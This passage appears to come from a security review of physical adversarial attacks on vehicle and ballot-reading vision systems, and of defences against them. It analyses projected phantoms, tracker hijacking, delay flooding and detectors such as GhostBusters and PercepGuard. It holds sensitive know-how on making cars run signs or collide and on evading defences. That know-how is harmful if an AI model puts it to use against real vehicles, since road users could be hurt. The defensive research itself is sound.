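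A physical copy's closeness to the digital perturbation can be a poor guide to its effect, because some pixels affect the model more than others. Suppose that a model's score rises by 3 for each unit of change in pixel A and by 0.1 for each unit in pixel B. A perturbation of 2 units in both raises the score by 6.2. A copy that loses the change in B still raises the score by 6.0, while a copy that loses the change in A raises it by only 0.2, even though both have the same pixel error. A useful measure of fidelity would weight each pixel by its effect on the model, but an attacker can calculate those weights only with white-box access or a good substitute model.

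The attacker may also do better by not copying a digital perturbation. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which the attacker could only query the ballot classifiers. Printing weakened most of the attacks and made some fail completely. One attack, which adjusts random squares of noise, fooled ResNet-20 on 99.6% of digital files but on none of the printed bubbles. Another worked better after printing against six of eight classifiers. Its success against VGG-16 rose from 18% on files to 44% in print.

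The stronger attack used a substitute model to compute its noise. For the printed test, Acharya and colleagues trained that model on scanned bubbles instead of digital files, so the printed attack was not a copy of the digital one. The training alone does not explain the gain, since two other attacks that used a substitute trained on scans did not generally improve. Still, the result fits SPAA's finding that computing an image through a model of the projection works much better than trying to reproduce a ready-made digital example. Attackers who can optimise for what the camera will record seem better off doing that than trying to reproduce a digital perturbation faithfully.

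### A limit that measurement does not remove

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the light source could also produce the corrected image. In full sun, a projector like SLAP's can barely brighten a sign, so an attacker who measured that limit exactly and corrected for it instantly would still not have enough light to show the pattern.

This argument applies best to projectors when the surroundings are dim and the surface stays still. SLAP almost always succeeded in its dimmest tests, so little of the gap remained. In bright daylight, most of the gap for projectors probably comes from their light being too weak, which better modelling cannot fix. Screens keep more of their range as the light increases, but they cover only a small part of the scene.

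### When digital tests overstate or understate a threat

DetStorm appears to reverse the usual gap, because its longest delays were greater outdoors than in simulation.

| Processor | Longest delay, simulated | Longest delay, outdoors | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 4.38 s | 8.1 s | 85% |
| Jetson TX2 | 3.8 s | 6.05 s | 59% |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 1.52 s | 3 s | 97% |
| RTX 3070 | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 20% |
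| RTX 3080 | 0.4 s | 0.56 s | 40% |

The simulation and the outdoor tests are not comparable. In the simulation, Muller and colleagues added patterns to public driving footage and changed no pixel by more than 70 levels out of 255. Outdoors they had no such cap, and they could point the projector at walls and garage doors as the car turned or parked. A nearby wall can fill much of the picture, and the delay grows steeply with the share of it that the attacker can light. A maximum is also a poor basis for comparing two tests because it depends on a single extreme case.

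Whether the slowdown was larger in simulation or outdoors also depends on the unit of measurement. As a multiple of the normal delay, the largest slowdown fell from about 77 in simulation to 49 outdoors on the RTX 2080 Ti and from about 93 to 42 on the RTX 3080, but rose from 3.5 to 17 on the RTX 3070. DetStorm's results therefore show that its simulation was not a worst case, but not that real light strengthens the attack.

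A digital test understates a physical threat whenever it imposes limits that a real attacker can ignore. The usual example is a cap on pixel changes, since someone with a projector may not care whether passers-by notice the light. A digital test can also miss an image that works only after a camera has recorded it, like the perturbations that Acharya's group computed from scans. Real light also causes errors by itself, as plain white light did in *Projecting Trouble*, and these errors help an attacker who only wants the system to fail.

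More often, digital tests overstate the threat. They may change the sky, darken pixels that a projector can only brighten, or count an image as a success when it barely fools the model. They may also leave out software that the victim would run, such as the denoising network in the ballot tests.

Digital tests can give defenders the wrong ranking of how well models resist physical attacks. Mahmood's group judged noise of up to 8 levels unnoticeable on files and up to 16 levels unnoticeable in print. On files at 8 levels, CaiT read every altered bubble correctly and ResNet-20 misread all of them. In print at 16 levels, CaiT misread 86% and ResNet-20 misread 4%. An election office that chose between the two based on the digital results would have picked CaiT, which was far easier to fool with a printed ballot.

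## When a misread frame changes what the vehicle does

A car's planner acts only on tracked objects, and trackers filter out occasional errors. An attack can therefore fool a detector in most frames without changing the car's path, while another attack may change the path by fooling the detector in only three or four frames.

### How a tracker fills the gaps

Suppose a tracker adds an object after 4 detections in a row and removes it after 6 misses in a row. These are the settings Wang and colleagues give for Baidu's Apollo driving software in their 2023 simulation study. The table shows what happens over one second of video at 30 frames per second.

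| Attack | Per-frame success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a tracked car for 4 frames, fails for 1, and repeats | 80% | The tracker never removes the car |
| Fails for 6 frames, then hides the car for 24 | 80% | The tracker removes the car on the sixth miss |
| Shows a false pedestrian for 3 frames, fails for 1, and repeats | about 75% | The tracker never adds the pedestrian |
| Shows a false pedestrian for 4 frames in a row, then stops | 13% | The tracker adds the pedestrian |

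In the first case, each new detection resets the count of misses. In the second, the tracker also needs four new detections after the attack ends before it adds the car back. The car is therefore missing from the planner's input for about 0.7 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 10 metres. The two attacks have the same per-frame success rate and differ only in the order of their failures.

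### The 98% estimate

Later papers on tracking attacks often repeat that an attack on detection alone must succeed at least 98% of the time over 60 consecutive frames. The figure comes from Jia and colleagues, who divided 59 by 60 to get 98.3%. Their tracker removed an object only after 60 consecutive misses, so an attack that fails once in every 60 frames never makes the tracker remove the object.

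If a tracker drops an object only after missing it in 60 consecutive frames, an attack's average success rate doesn't determine whether the object disappears. An attack that fools 59 of 60 frames has a success rate of 98.3%, but the one remaining detection resets the count and the tracker keeps the object. An attack that fools every frame for two seconds (60 frames at 30 frames per second) would make the tracker drop the object, even if it failed for the rest of the drive and had a low average.

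The estimate also depends on the tracker's frame limit. Jia's group took its limit of 60 frames, or two seconds at 30 frames per second, from an earlier tracking paper, and noted that real systems usually use shorter limits. With Apollo's limit of 6 frames, the same division gives 5/6, or 83%, and with the 5 frames that Wang's group lists for Autoware.AI, another driving system, it gives 80%. If failures are independent, an attack that hides an object in 90% of frames has a 53% chance of hiding it for 6 frames in a row but only a 0.2% chance for 60. The 98% figure therefore applies only to a tracker with a 60-frame limit, and only to erasing an object that the tracker already follows.

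### Stop signs in a driving simulator

Wang's group tested whether published attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They filmed printed adversarial signs on a real road from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often four detectors missed the sign in each of nine distance bands. In a driving simulator, they removed stop-sign detections at random at the same rates. The simulated car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. Although one attack had an average per-frame success rate of 71.2%, the car did not cross the stop line in any run.

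That 71.2% is misleading because the average counts the five distance bands beyond 20 metres as near-perfect successes, even though the detector, YOLOv2, never found the unaltered sign in any of them. By the same measure, an unaltered sign would have a "success rate" of about 66%. Eykholt's sticker tests excluded such frames.

The attacks were also weak while the car still had room to stop. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres, so the attack has to make the tracker lose the sign before the car gets that close. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90% of frames under one attack.

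Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work between the furthest distance at which the detector finds the sign and the last point at which the car can brake. They also gave more weight to small signs. Earlier attacks had trained on all sizes equally, but a car at constant speed takes as many frames to go from 40 metres to 20 as from 20 metres to the sign, and the sign only doubles in size in the image over the first 20 metres. The number of frames in which the sign is *s* pixels wide is therefore proportional to 1/*s*².

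| Detector | Success at all distances, before and after | Success at critical distances, before and after | Runs that crossed the stop line after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2%, 87.8% | 33.1%, 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3%, 70.4% | 33.8%, 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0%, 62.3% | 26.6%, 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The 10% figure required an extra smoothness term. Although the redesigned YOLOv5 attack had a lower overall per-frame rate than the original YOLOv2 attack, it often made the car run the sign, which the original never did. The detectors and some of the speeds differ, but the comparison is good evidence that an overall average can rank attacks wrongly.

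However, the original attacks, which target detection alone, sometimes affected driving. In a separate test at 35 mph with gentle braking, the original YOLOv5 attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. Harder braking reduced both rates to zero. Printed T-shirt patterns that hide pedestrians also caused simulated collisions in about 47% of runs before any redesign.

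Braking distance matters for projected attacks too. SLAP's road test hid a stop sign between about 18 and 7 metres from a car moving at 10 to 15 km/h, which can stop within a few metres. At 30 mph, hiding the sign over most of that range would be too late to matter if the tracker had already started tracking it. The projection would have to work from further away, where the sign is smaller in the image and the camera blurs more of the pattern.

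### Signs that stay in memory

The sign memory that Wang and colleagues found in commercial cars lasts much longer than a tracker's. They displayed a real sign in front of each parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory in every trial, while the fourth, which supported only stop signs, never did.

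This design makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Divide the car's approach into *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and suppose an attack works in each stretch with probability *p*. Hiding a sign requires success in every stretch, while a false sign needs only one:

P(hide) = *p*^*m*, and P(fake) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

With five stretches and *p* = 0.5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking succeeds 97%. The formula assumes the stretches are independent. If a pattern either works for the whole approach or not at all, both rates are 50%. Real attacks probably fall between these two cases.

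Wang's group applied a version of this formula to a printed attack they measured outdoors. The attack hid a stop sign in 87% of frames on average, but its estimated success over a whole approach was 45%. The estimate for a false sign from the attack's original researchers was 88%. Against detectors the attacks had not targeted, the estimates fell to 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for faking one.

The finding suggests that a phantom sign could disappear after a second and remain in the car's memory, whereas an attacker who hides a real sign with projected light must keep the pattern effective throughout the approach. This is an inference, since the group showed the cars real signs and tried no time shorter than one second. The earlier phantom tests on a Tesla and a Mobileye suggest that less than a second can be enough. The commercial-car tests measured what the cars displayed to the driver,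 not whether they braked.

### Dragging the tracker's box away

An attacker can also leave an object in the tracker's list but make the tracker record it in the wrong place. Muller, Man and colleagues (2022) did this with projected light in *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers*. Their attack, AttrackZone, targets Siamese trackers, which compare a stored picture of an object with each new frame. The tracker produces a heatmap of likely matches and places its box where the match is strongest.

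AttrackZone computes a pattern to project onto the surfaces around the object. The pattern weakens the match at the object's true position and strengthens it where the attacker wants the box to go. AttrackZone uses a three-dimensional map of the scene to exclude areas that cannot show a projection, such as the sky. It also tests each pattern against a Kalman filter and discards any whose effect the filter would largely correct. Moving the box of a car ahead out of the lane could cause a crash, and moving a parked car's box into the lane could cause an emergency stop.

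The paper's headline result is that AttrackZone achieved its goal 92% of the time and took 0.3 to 3 seconds on average. Success was lower in real scenes:

| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Edited test videos | 95.5% |
| Simulated driving | 91.1% |
| Real scenes, patterns computed in advance | 89.0% |
| Real scenes, patterns computed during the attack | 80.8% |

The average of the top three rows is 92%, so the headline figure appears to come mostly from edited and simulated video. The live version produced only 2.5 patterns per second, so a car at 50 km/h would travel 5.6 metres between updates. A loss of only eight percentage points suggests that the attack tolerates out-of-date patterns fairly well, but there were only 22 live drives. No vehicle steered or braked in response to an attack, which counted as a success when the box in the recorded video left its original area or reached the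 centre of the picture.

In *WIP*, a short work-in-progress paper, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected that the attack usually works only at night and that no driving system they knew of directly used a single-object Siamese tracker. Muller's group largely agreed about the lighting. It ran its street tests at night and wrote that daytime attacks would need a much more powerful projector. But it argued that some commercial products track several objects by running a separate Siamese tracker for each.

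The objection about trackers is convincing for cars. Their trackers usually link boxes from a detector, and AttrackZone does not stop the detector from reporting the real object. The objection is weaker for security cameras, which AttrackZone also targeted and which use Siamese trackers. However, the physical tests included only one pedestrian scene.

### A hijack in four frames

All four critics later developed a rival attack, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented in *ControlLoc* at CCS, a computer security conference. The attack targets the kind of tracker that driving systems use and replaces the projector with a screen on the back of a car.

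The attack moves the detected box as far sideways as it can while still matching the tracker's box. If two boxes of the same size and width *w* are offset sideways by *d*, their overlap is (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*). For a box 100 pixels wide and a tracker that requires an overlap of 0.3, the largest shift is 53 pixels. The Kalman filter converts part of that shift into sideways speed. The screen then shows images that hide the real car from the detector for three frames, while the tracker keeps moving its box in the false direction. When the detector finds the car again, its box no longer matches the tracker's, so the tracker treats the car as a new object.

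Computing the image is difficult because the false box must survive non-maximum suppression (NMS) and have the right position and shape. Optimising for all of these at once tends to improve the position of a box that NMS will delete. ControlLoc therefore first raises the false box's score and lowers the real one's until only the false box survives, then adjusts the false box's position. Whenever the real box reappears, it goes back to adjusting the scores.

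On edited driving videos, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time and needed 2.8 frames on average. For the physical tests, Ma's group filmed the car and its screen in 72 combinations of position, background and light, with five videos of each, and ran Apollo's detector and tracker on them. The average success rate was 79%:

| Conditions | Approximate ambient light | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy day | 8,000 lux | 87% |
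| Sunny day | 20,000 lux | 77% |
| Night | 70 lux | 73% |

Unlike AttrackZone, ControlLoc works in daylight, and it did worst at night, when the screen caused glare. It lost much less effectiveness in sunlight than Hoory's screens did. One reason may be that a hijack needs to succeed in only a few frames, whereas Hoory's group counted every frame, though the screens and detectors also differed. ControlLoc still requires white-box access to the detector.

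The same tests correct an earlier result from Jia's group, which had reported that tracker hijacking worked nearly every time with three altered frames. Ma and colleagues explain that the earlier evaluation placed the false boxes by hand instead of making a detector produce them. When they computed images with the method from Jia's appendix, the attack succeeded about 21% of the time on edited video and never in the physical tests. Qi Alfred Chen of UC Irvine co-wrote both papers, which makes the correction more credible. He also co-wrote *WIP* and both UC Irvine studies, so agreement among these papers is not independent confirmation.

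To estimate the effect on driving, Ma's group fed the box movements from its physical tests into Apollo running in a simulator. The move-out version caused collisions in about 72% of runs. The move-in version caused unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3% of runs according to the paper's abstract, but 82.9% according to its results section. Move-out attacks often failed at 10 km/h because the tracker recovered before the vehicle reached the car ahead. At high speeds, move-in attacks sometimes failed because the vehicle passed before the false object entered its path.

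### Vehicles that reacted for themselves

The evidence on how vehicles react to projected or displayed images comes from researchers' tests, which cannot show whether or how often anyone has used such images maliciously on public roads. The phantom demonstrations are still valuable because a complete commercial system reacted when a Tesla slowed or stopped. DetStorm's braking and collisions happened only in simulation.

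Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, measured how a small robot car on an indoor track reacted to projected false lane lines. The car steered towards a point that a network computed from the lower half of each camera frame. In each of ten trials, the car drove normally for five seconds, and then a projector added the false lines to the track for eight seconds.

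Under attack, the steering command differed from its normal average by 0.274 on the platform's own scale, compared with 0.018 in runs without an attack. Results varied widely across the ten trials, with a standard deviation of 0.125. That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.36, which is wider than the paper's but still far above the baseline. A one-step digital attack that changed the pixels directly had almost the same effect, at 0.272.

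The car had no tracker, so a misread frame could affect the steering immediately. It also had only one camera and travelled at 1 to 2 metres per second. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether it left its lane or hit anything, so the trial shows that projected lines can change a steering command but not how dangerous the change was. They also report no trial with plain projected light, which might have disturbed the steering even without false lines.

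## Defences and what they cost

Each defence relies on a feature of the attack that is hard to avoid. A patch covers a small area but has to outweigh the rest of the image, a phantom pedestrian has no physical body, and an image of a person on the back of a truck moves at the truck's speed. Each check lowers accuracy, adds computing time, causes false alarms or makes the system miss real objects, and an attacker who knows about a check can often plan around it.

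### Small areas that decide the answer

A printed patch usually works by overwhelming the rest of the picture, so it causes errors in almost any scene. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses this property to detect patches. It finds the part of the picture that most supports the classifier's answer, pastes that part onto a set of clean pictures, and counts how many of them then receive the same label.

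A large cut-out can also cause errors by covering the object underneath, so the system repeats the pasting with random noise of the same shape. If the cut-out changes most answers but the noise leaves the classifier confident, the cut-out is probably an attack. The researchers set the alarm threshold using only clean pictures, so the method needs no examples of attacks. On average, it detected 96.2% of attacks and passed 95.4% of clean pictures.

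The main drawback is the time this takes. With 100 clean pictures, each suspicious region needs 200 extra classifications. For a camera running at 30 frames per second, that is 6,000 a second if each frame has one such region.

Lovisotto and colleagues ran SentiNet on frames showing a stop sign under SLAP's projected patterns, and over 95% of the frames escaped detection, with individual results ranging from 93% to 100%. The results at 120 lux, from 93% to 95%, are the most informative because the patterns fooled the classifiers in nearly every frame there. At 600 lux, Gtsrb-CNN still recognised the sign in most frames, so SentiNet may often have had no successful attack to detect.

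SLAP's patterns evade SentiNet because they cover the whole sign, which fills most of the cropped picture the classifier receives. Chou's group argued that an attacker can evade SentiNet only by weakening the patch until it stops working on most pictures. That is a problem for an attacker who wants one patch for every scene, but a projected pattern only has to work on the sign it lights. SentiNet also starts from the classifier's output, so it has no obvious starting point when an attack makes a detector report nothing. A screen on the back of a car fits SentiNet's assumptions better because it is compact and has a fixed outline.

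### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds altered pictures, with their correct labels, to a network's training examples. Lovisotto's group retrained both of its sign classifiers from scratch this way, with alterations computed by the one-step method, and tested the retrained classifiers on the videos it had already recorded. The table shows the share of frames in which each classifier missed the stop sign.

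| Ambient light | Gtsrb-CNN, original | Gtsrb-CNN, retrained | Lisa-CNN, original | Lisa-CNN, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 20.2% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| 180 lux | 90.5% | 23.6% | 100.0% | 0.9% |
| 300 lux | 56.5% | 48.2% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| 440 lux | 56.3% | 40.2% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| 600 lux | 12.8% | 10.9% | 69.1% | 0.0% |

According to the paper's summary, retraining stopped up to 80% of attacks, which matches the result for Gtsrb-CNN at 120 lux. Lisa-CNN did much better, while Gtsrb-CNN gained only eight percentage points at 300 lux. The lighting does not explain that small gain, because the retrained Gtsrb-CNN recognised the sign in every frame at 300 lux when the projected pattern came from one of the other three networks.

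Retraining lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 98.47% to 98.08% for Gtsrb-CNN and from 95.90% to 95.55% for Lisa-CNN, in each case about four more mistakes per 1,000 signs. Gtsrb-CNN originally made about 15 mistakes per 1,000, so its errors rose by about a quarter.

An attacker would naturally respond by computing a new pattern against the retrained network. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try this, so their results show how well old patterns transfer to a changed network. That is a fair test for an attacker who cannot obtain the retrained network, but the success rate could be much higher for one with white-box access.

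The group also tried resizing and padding each picture at random before classification, which should disrupt a finely tuned pattern. The defence failed because SLAP already optimises its patterns over random changes of size and position. At 600 lux, Gtsrb-CNN missed the sign in 51% of frames with this defence and 13% without it, apparently because the classifier performed poorly on resized pictures.

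Training has helped less against some other attacks. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that uses lidar to mislead a network that predicts where other vehicles will go. Retraining that network on attacked examples cut the collision rate only from 40% to 35% and raised the network's average error in normal scenes from 2.18 to 2.22 metres.

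Phantoms are harder to defend against, because the detector correctly identifies what the picture shows. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses distorted pictures that look like real vehicles from a particular viewpoint, and argues that adversarial training cannot cover every possible shape and angle of such pictures. A detector trained to ignore pictures of cars might also miss real cars. The Ben-Gurion group therefore left the detector unchanged and added a second model to check its output.

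### Flat pictures and odd light

When BGU (2020) announced the work, the checking model judged an object's context, surface and reflected light. The group reported an AUC of 0.99 for this early version. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve plots the share of phantoms detected against the share of real objects wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold changes. The area equals the chance that a random phantom gets a higher suspicion score than a random real object:

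AUC = P(phantom's score > real object's score).

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But two detectors with the same AUC can behave very differently. Suppose detector A scores 99% of phantoms above every real sign and the other 1% below every real sign. Its AUC is 0.99, and it can catch 99% of phantoms with no false alarms. Detector B scores 1% of real signs above every phantom and the rest below every phantom. Its AUC is also 0.99, but it cannot catch any phantoms without also flagging 1% of real signs.

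The later version, GhostBusters, is closer to detector A. Nassi and colleagues report that it caught 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms. It uses four small networks:

- The context network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network receives the sign in full colour and looks for textures such as bricks or leaves.
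- The light network receives only the brightness of each pixel, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a painted one.
- The depth network receives a map of how far each pixel moved between frames, which shows whether the scene has depth or moves together like a flat picture.

A fifth network combines the outputs of the other four. A single network trained on the same pictures caught 97.6% of phantoms with no false alarms, but the four-part design resisted eight standard white-box attacks much better. Processing each sign takes only 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics processor.

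The absence of false alarms is limited evidence, because the group tuned the alarm threshold to produce that result and the test set had only 5,108 pictures. If half of them showed real signs, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.12% could still produce none. The real signs came from night drives through city streets, and the phantoms came from projections onto nine surfaces. If the group split the pictures at random, near-identical video frames may have ended up in both the training and test sets.

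These tests provide little evidence about the billboard attack that stopped the Tesla, because a screen is smooth and emits its own light. An attacker's best way to evade the defence is to show a sign where a real one would be plausible, on a surface that does not distort it. A flat sign also gives the depth network little useful information, so the decision would depend mainly on context and light.

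Phantom detectors that cite this work include PhaDe and DeGhost, both published in 2024. PhaDe's stated aim is practical detection for autonomous vehicles, and the practicality of any such detector depends largely on its false alarm rate.

### False alarms per hour

A car checks so many objects that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues used real driving videos with about 130,000 objects in 1,600 clips of 40 seconds each. That is 17.8 hours of driving, or roughly 7,300 objects an hour. If a detector checks each object once, the number of false alarms per hour is about 7,300 times its false-alarm rate.

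| False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|
| 5% | 365 |
| 1% | 73 |
| 0.1% | 7 |
| 0.01% | 0.7 |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the car would get a false alarm about every ten seconds. Real attacks would be so rare that nearly every alarm would be false, so the car could not safely brake or ignore the object every time.

Checking fewer objects reduces the number of false alarms. If only one object in 100 would make the car brake or swerve, and the car checked only those, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about four false alarms an hour. A detector limited to road signs also checks fewer objects. At a false-alarm rate of 0.12%, a car that passes 200 signs an hour would get about one false alarm every four hours.

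### Movement over time

Man and colleagues built PercepGuard to check whether an object moves like the class of object the detector has labelled it as. For each tracked object, a network predicts the class from the position, height and width of the bounding box in successive frames. If that class differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. Five frames are usually enough. Because the method uses only boxes and labels, it applies whether a sticker, screen or projector caused the error.

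PercepGuard wrongly flagged about 5% of real objects and caught nearly every simulated patch that wasn't designed to evade it. The table shows its results against attackers who knew how it worked and tried to make a car look and move like a person. In the second version, the network also received the defended car's speed and the object's speed relative to it.

| What the attacker could change | Detected from boxes alone | Detected from boxes and speeds |
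|---|---|---|
| A patch on the target, up to 60 by 60 pixels | 86% | 99% |
| Most of the scene except the sky | 42% | 97% |
| The patch and the lidar data | Not tested | 98% |
| The patch and the car's speed sensor | Not tested | 85% |
| The patch, the lidar data and the speed sensor | Not tested | 73% |

The second row matters most for projectors, which can light the road and walls around a car as well as the car itself. This lets the attacker move the box as well as change its label, and PercepGuard missed more than half of these attacks when it had only boxes. Adding speeds seems to solve the problem, but some of the improvement may come from a change of data, because the researchers tested boxes alone on real driving videos and added speeds in a simulator.

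The group also ran driving tests with a 40-inch screen on the back of a truck and a projector in the car behind. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks and missed two at 2 mph, a speed at which a truck can be mistaken for a pedestrian. The evidence on projected patterns is thin because they fooled the detector in only 27% of attempts, or 20% when the attackers also tried to evade PercepGuard.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports a less favourable result for PercepGuard, an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 attacked sequences. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, so at least one of the two was 78% or lower. The researchers who ran the test had to construct the sequences themselves, and their own competing defence scored between 0.812 and 0.834.

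Motion checks are weakest when the label stays correct, because a car whose box has drifted half a metre still moves like a car. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack*, the attackers shifted boxes slightly without changing the class, and PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 scenes. This result casts doubt on the suggestion by Man's group that PercepGuard could detect tracker hijacking, at least when the shifts are small.

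*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) describes a check for attacks on trackers. A separate network locates an object's parts, the system matches them to the tracker's boxes, and another network checks that the parts behave consistently over time. If an attack moves a box away from a car, the car's parts don't move with it. VOGUES detected 96.8% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, and evading it took perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier tracker attacks. A brighter light source could supply some of that strength at night, but little in daylight.

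Attacks that shine light into the lens can be detected in a different way, because the lens ghost overlaps the object it alters. The detector in *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) checks for this overlap and uses consistency over time to remove false alarms. In the worst case, its equal error rate was 5%, meaning that at one threshold it missed 5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of normal objects.

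Running several such checks on every object may take too long for a moving car. *PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, combines several kinds of reasoning about an object to detect wrong labels, and its requirements include real-time speed as well as robustness.

### Lidar, radar and flat signs

A second sensor can check whether an object has the right shape in space. Suppose a camera 1.5 metres above the road records what looks like a child 1.2 metres tall, standing 10 metres away. If the child is real, lidar measures about 10 metres to both the feet and the head. If the child is a picture on the road, the head is on tarmac 50 metres away, where a line from the camera past the top of a real child's head would meet the road. Lidar can easily detect this 40-metre difference. A pedestrian projected onto a wall fails a similar test, because every part of the figure is at the wall's distance.

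A stop sign on a billboard passes this test because real signs are flat too, but a vehicle could still use lidar to check for empty space beyond the sign's edge, which a real sign usually has. With beams 0.2 degrees apart, about 11 would fall across a 75 cm sign at 20 metres, which might be enough to find the edge. This check would not help against SLAP, which projects light onto a real sign and leaves its shape unchanged. Radar would not help either, because it cannot detect what a sign's face shows. A stored map that listed the stop sign would be more useful, as long as it was up to date.

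The drawback of a cross-check depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree. Suppose the camera misses 2% of real pedestrians and lidar independently misses 5%. A car that brakes when either sensor detects someone misses only 0.1% of pedestrians, but it brakes for every phantom that fools the camera. A car that brakes only when both do ignores those phantoms but misses 6.9% of pedestrians. The "better safe than sorry" policy that the Ben-Gurion group suspected in the Tesla is therefore reasonable, even though it leaves the car vulnerable to phantoms.

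An attacker might also try to fool both sensors at once. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested this on 400 recorded driving scenes. They added a picture of a car or pedestrian to the camera image and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. A detector that combined the two sensors accepted the false object in 342 scenes (85.5%), with rates of 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

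This is a serious objection to the idea that agreement between sensors proves an object is real. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could carry out the attack, because Khan and Hasan edited the data and used no projector, laser or other hardware. They also took their false objects from other recorded scenes, so the detector received realistic data with little in it to mark the objects as false. The combined figure does not show how much the camera picture contributed, which matters because the detector's main network, PointPillars, originally used only lidar points.

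A real attacker would have to estimate how the car's camera and lidar line up, then make both false signals appear in the same place at nearly the same time. The lidar in these recordings completes ten scans a second, and a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between scans. The false object would also have to move believably from one scan to the next, which experiments on single scenes do not test. Motion checks could therefore still help. PercepGuard caught 73% of simulated attacks even when the attacker controlled all of the camera, lidar and speed data.

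### Limits on the tracker's workload

Delay attacks such as DetStorm and TrackFlood flood the tracker with false objects, so the most direct defence is to limit how many detections the tracker accepts. Gu and colleagues tested TrackFlood against a filter that passes only the most confident detections in each frame from the detector to the tracker. A second version, meant to counter false objects spread across the picture, passes up to three detections from each region.

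For each limit, the table shows the share of ordinary detections kept when there was no attack and the total processing time under attack relative to normal. The attack changed each pixel by at most 8 levels.

| Limit per frame | RT-DETR, detections kept | RT-DETR, time | YOLO26, detections kept | YOLO26, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.08× | 100% | 1.17× |
| 40 | 97% | 1.07× | Not tested | Not tested |
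| 20 | 70% | 1.06× | Not tested | Not tested |
| 15 | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 1.16× |
| 10 | 42% | 1.01× | 95% | 1.10× |
| 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 67% | 1.03× |
| 3 per region | 33% | 1.04× | 88% | 1.09× |

At this attack strength, the strict limits do more harm than good. The attack never made this tracker miss a deadline, yet a limit of 10 discarded more than half of RT-DETR's ordinary detections and cut processing time by only a few per cent. Gu's group counted detections without checking whether they were correct, so some of the discarded ones may have been wrong.

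A loose limit makes more sense against a much stronger attack. At 32 levels, YOLOv10 produced an average of 238 detections per frame, compared with about 6 normally. A limit of 40 would remove five-sixths of the detections under attack and rarely affect an ordinary scene. This follows from the counts, but Gu and colleagues tested their limits only at 8 levels.

Limiting the number of objects accepted per frame does not fully limit how many the tracker stores. If the tracker keeps unmatched objects for 30 frames, a limit of 40 per frame could still let it accumulate about 1,200 false objects. TrackShield, a defence that works inside the tracker, also removes objects that are probably false. Older detectors would also need a limit before non-maximum suppression (NMS).

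DetStorm does not push the scores of its false boxes far above the detector's threshold, so a filter that keeps only the most confident detections would tend to drop them first. An attacker who knew about the filter could make the false objects score higher than the real ones. The tracker would then stay on schedule, but the filter would discard real cars and pedestrians, hiding them from the tracker.
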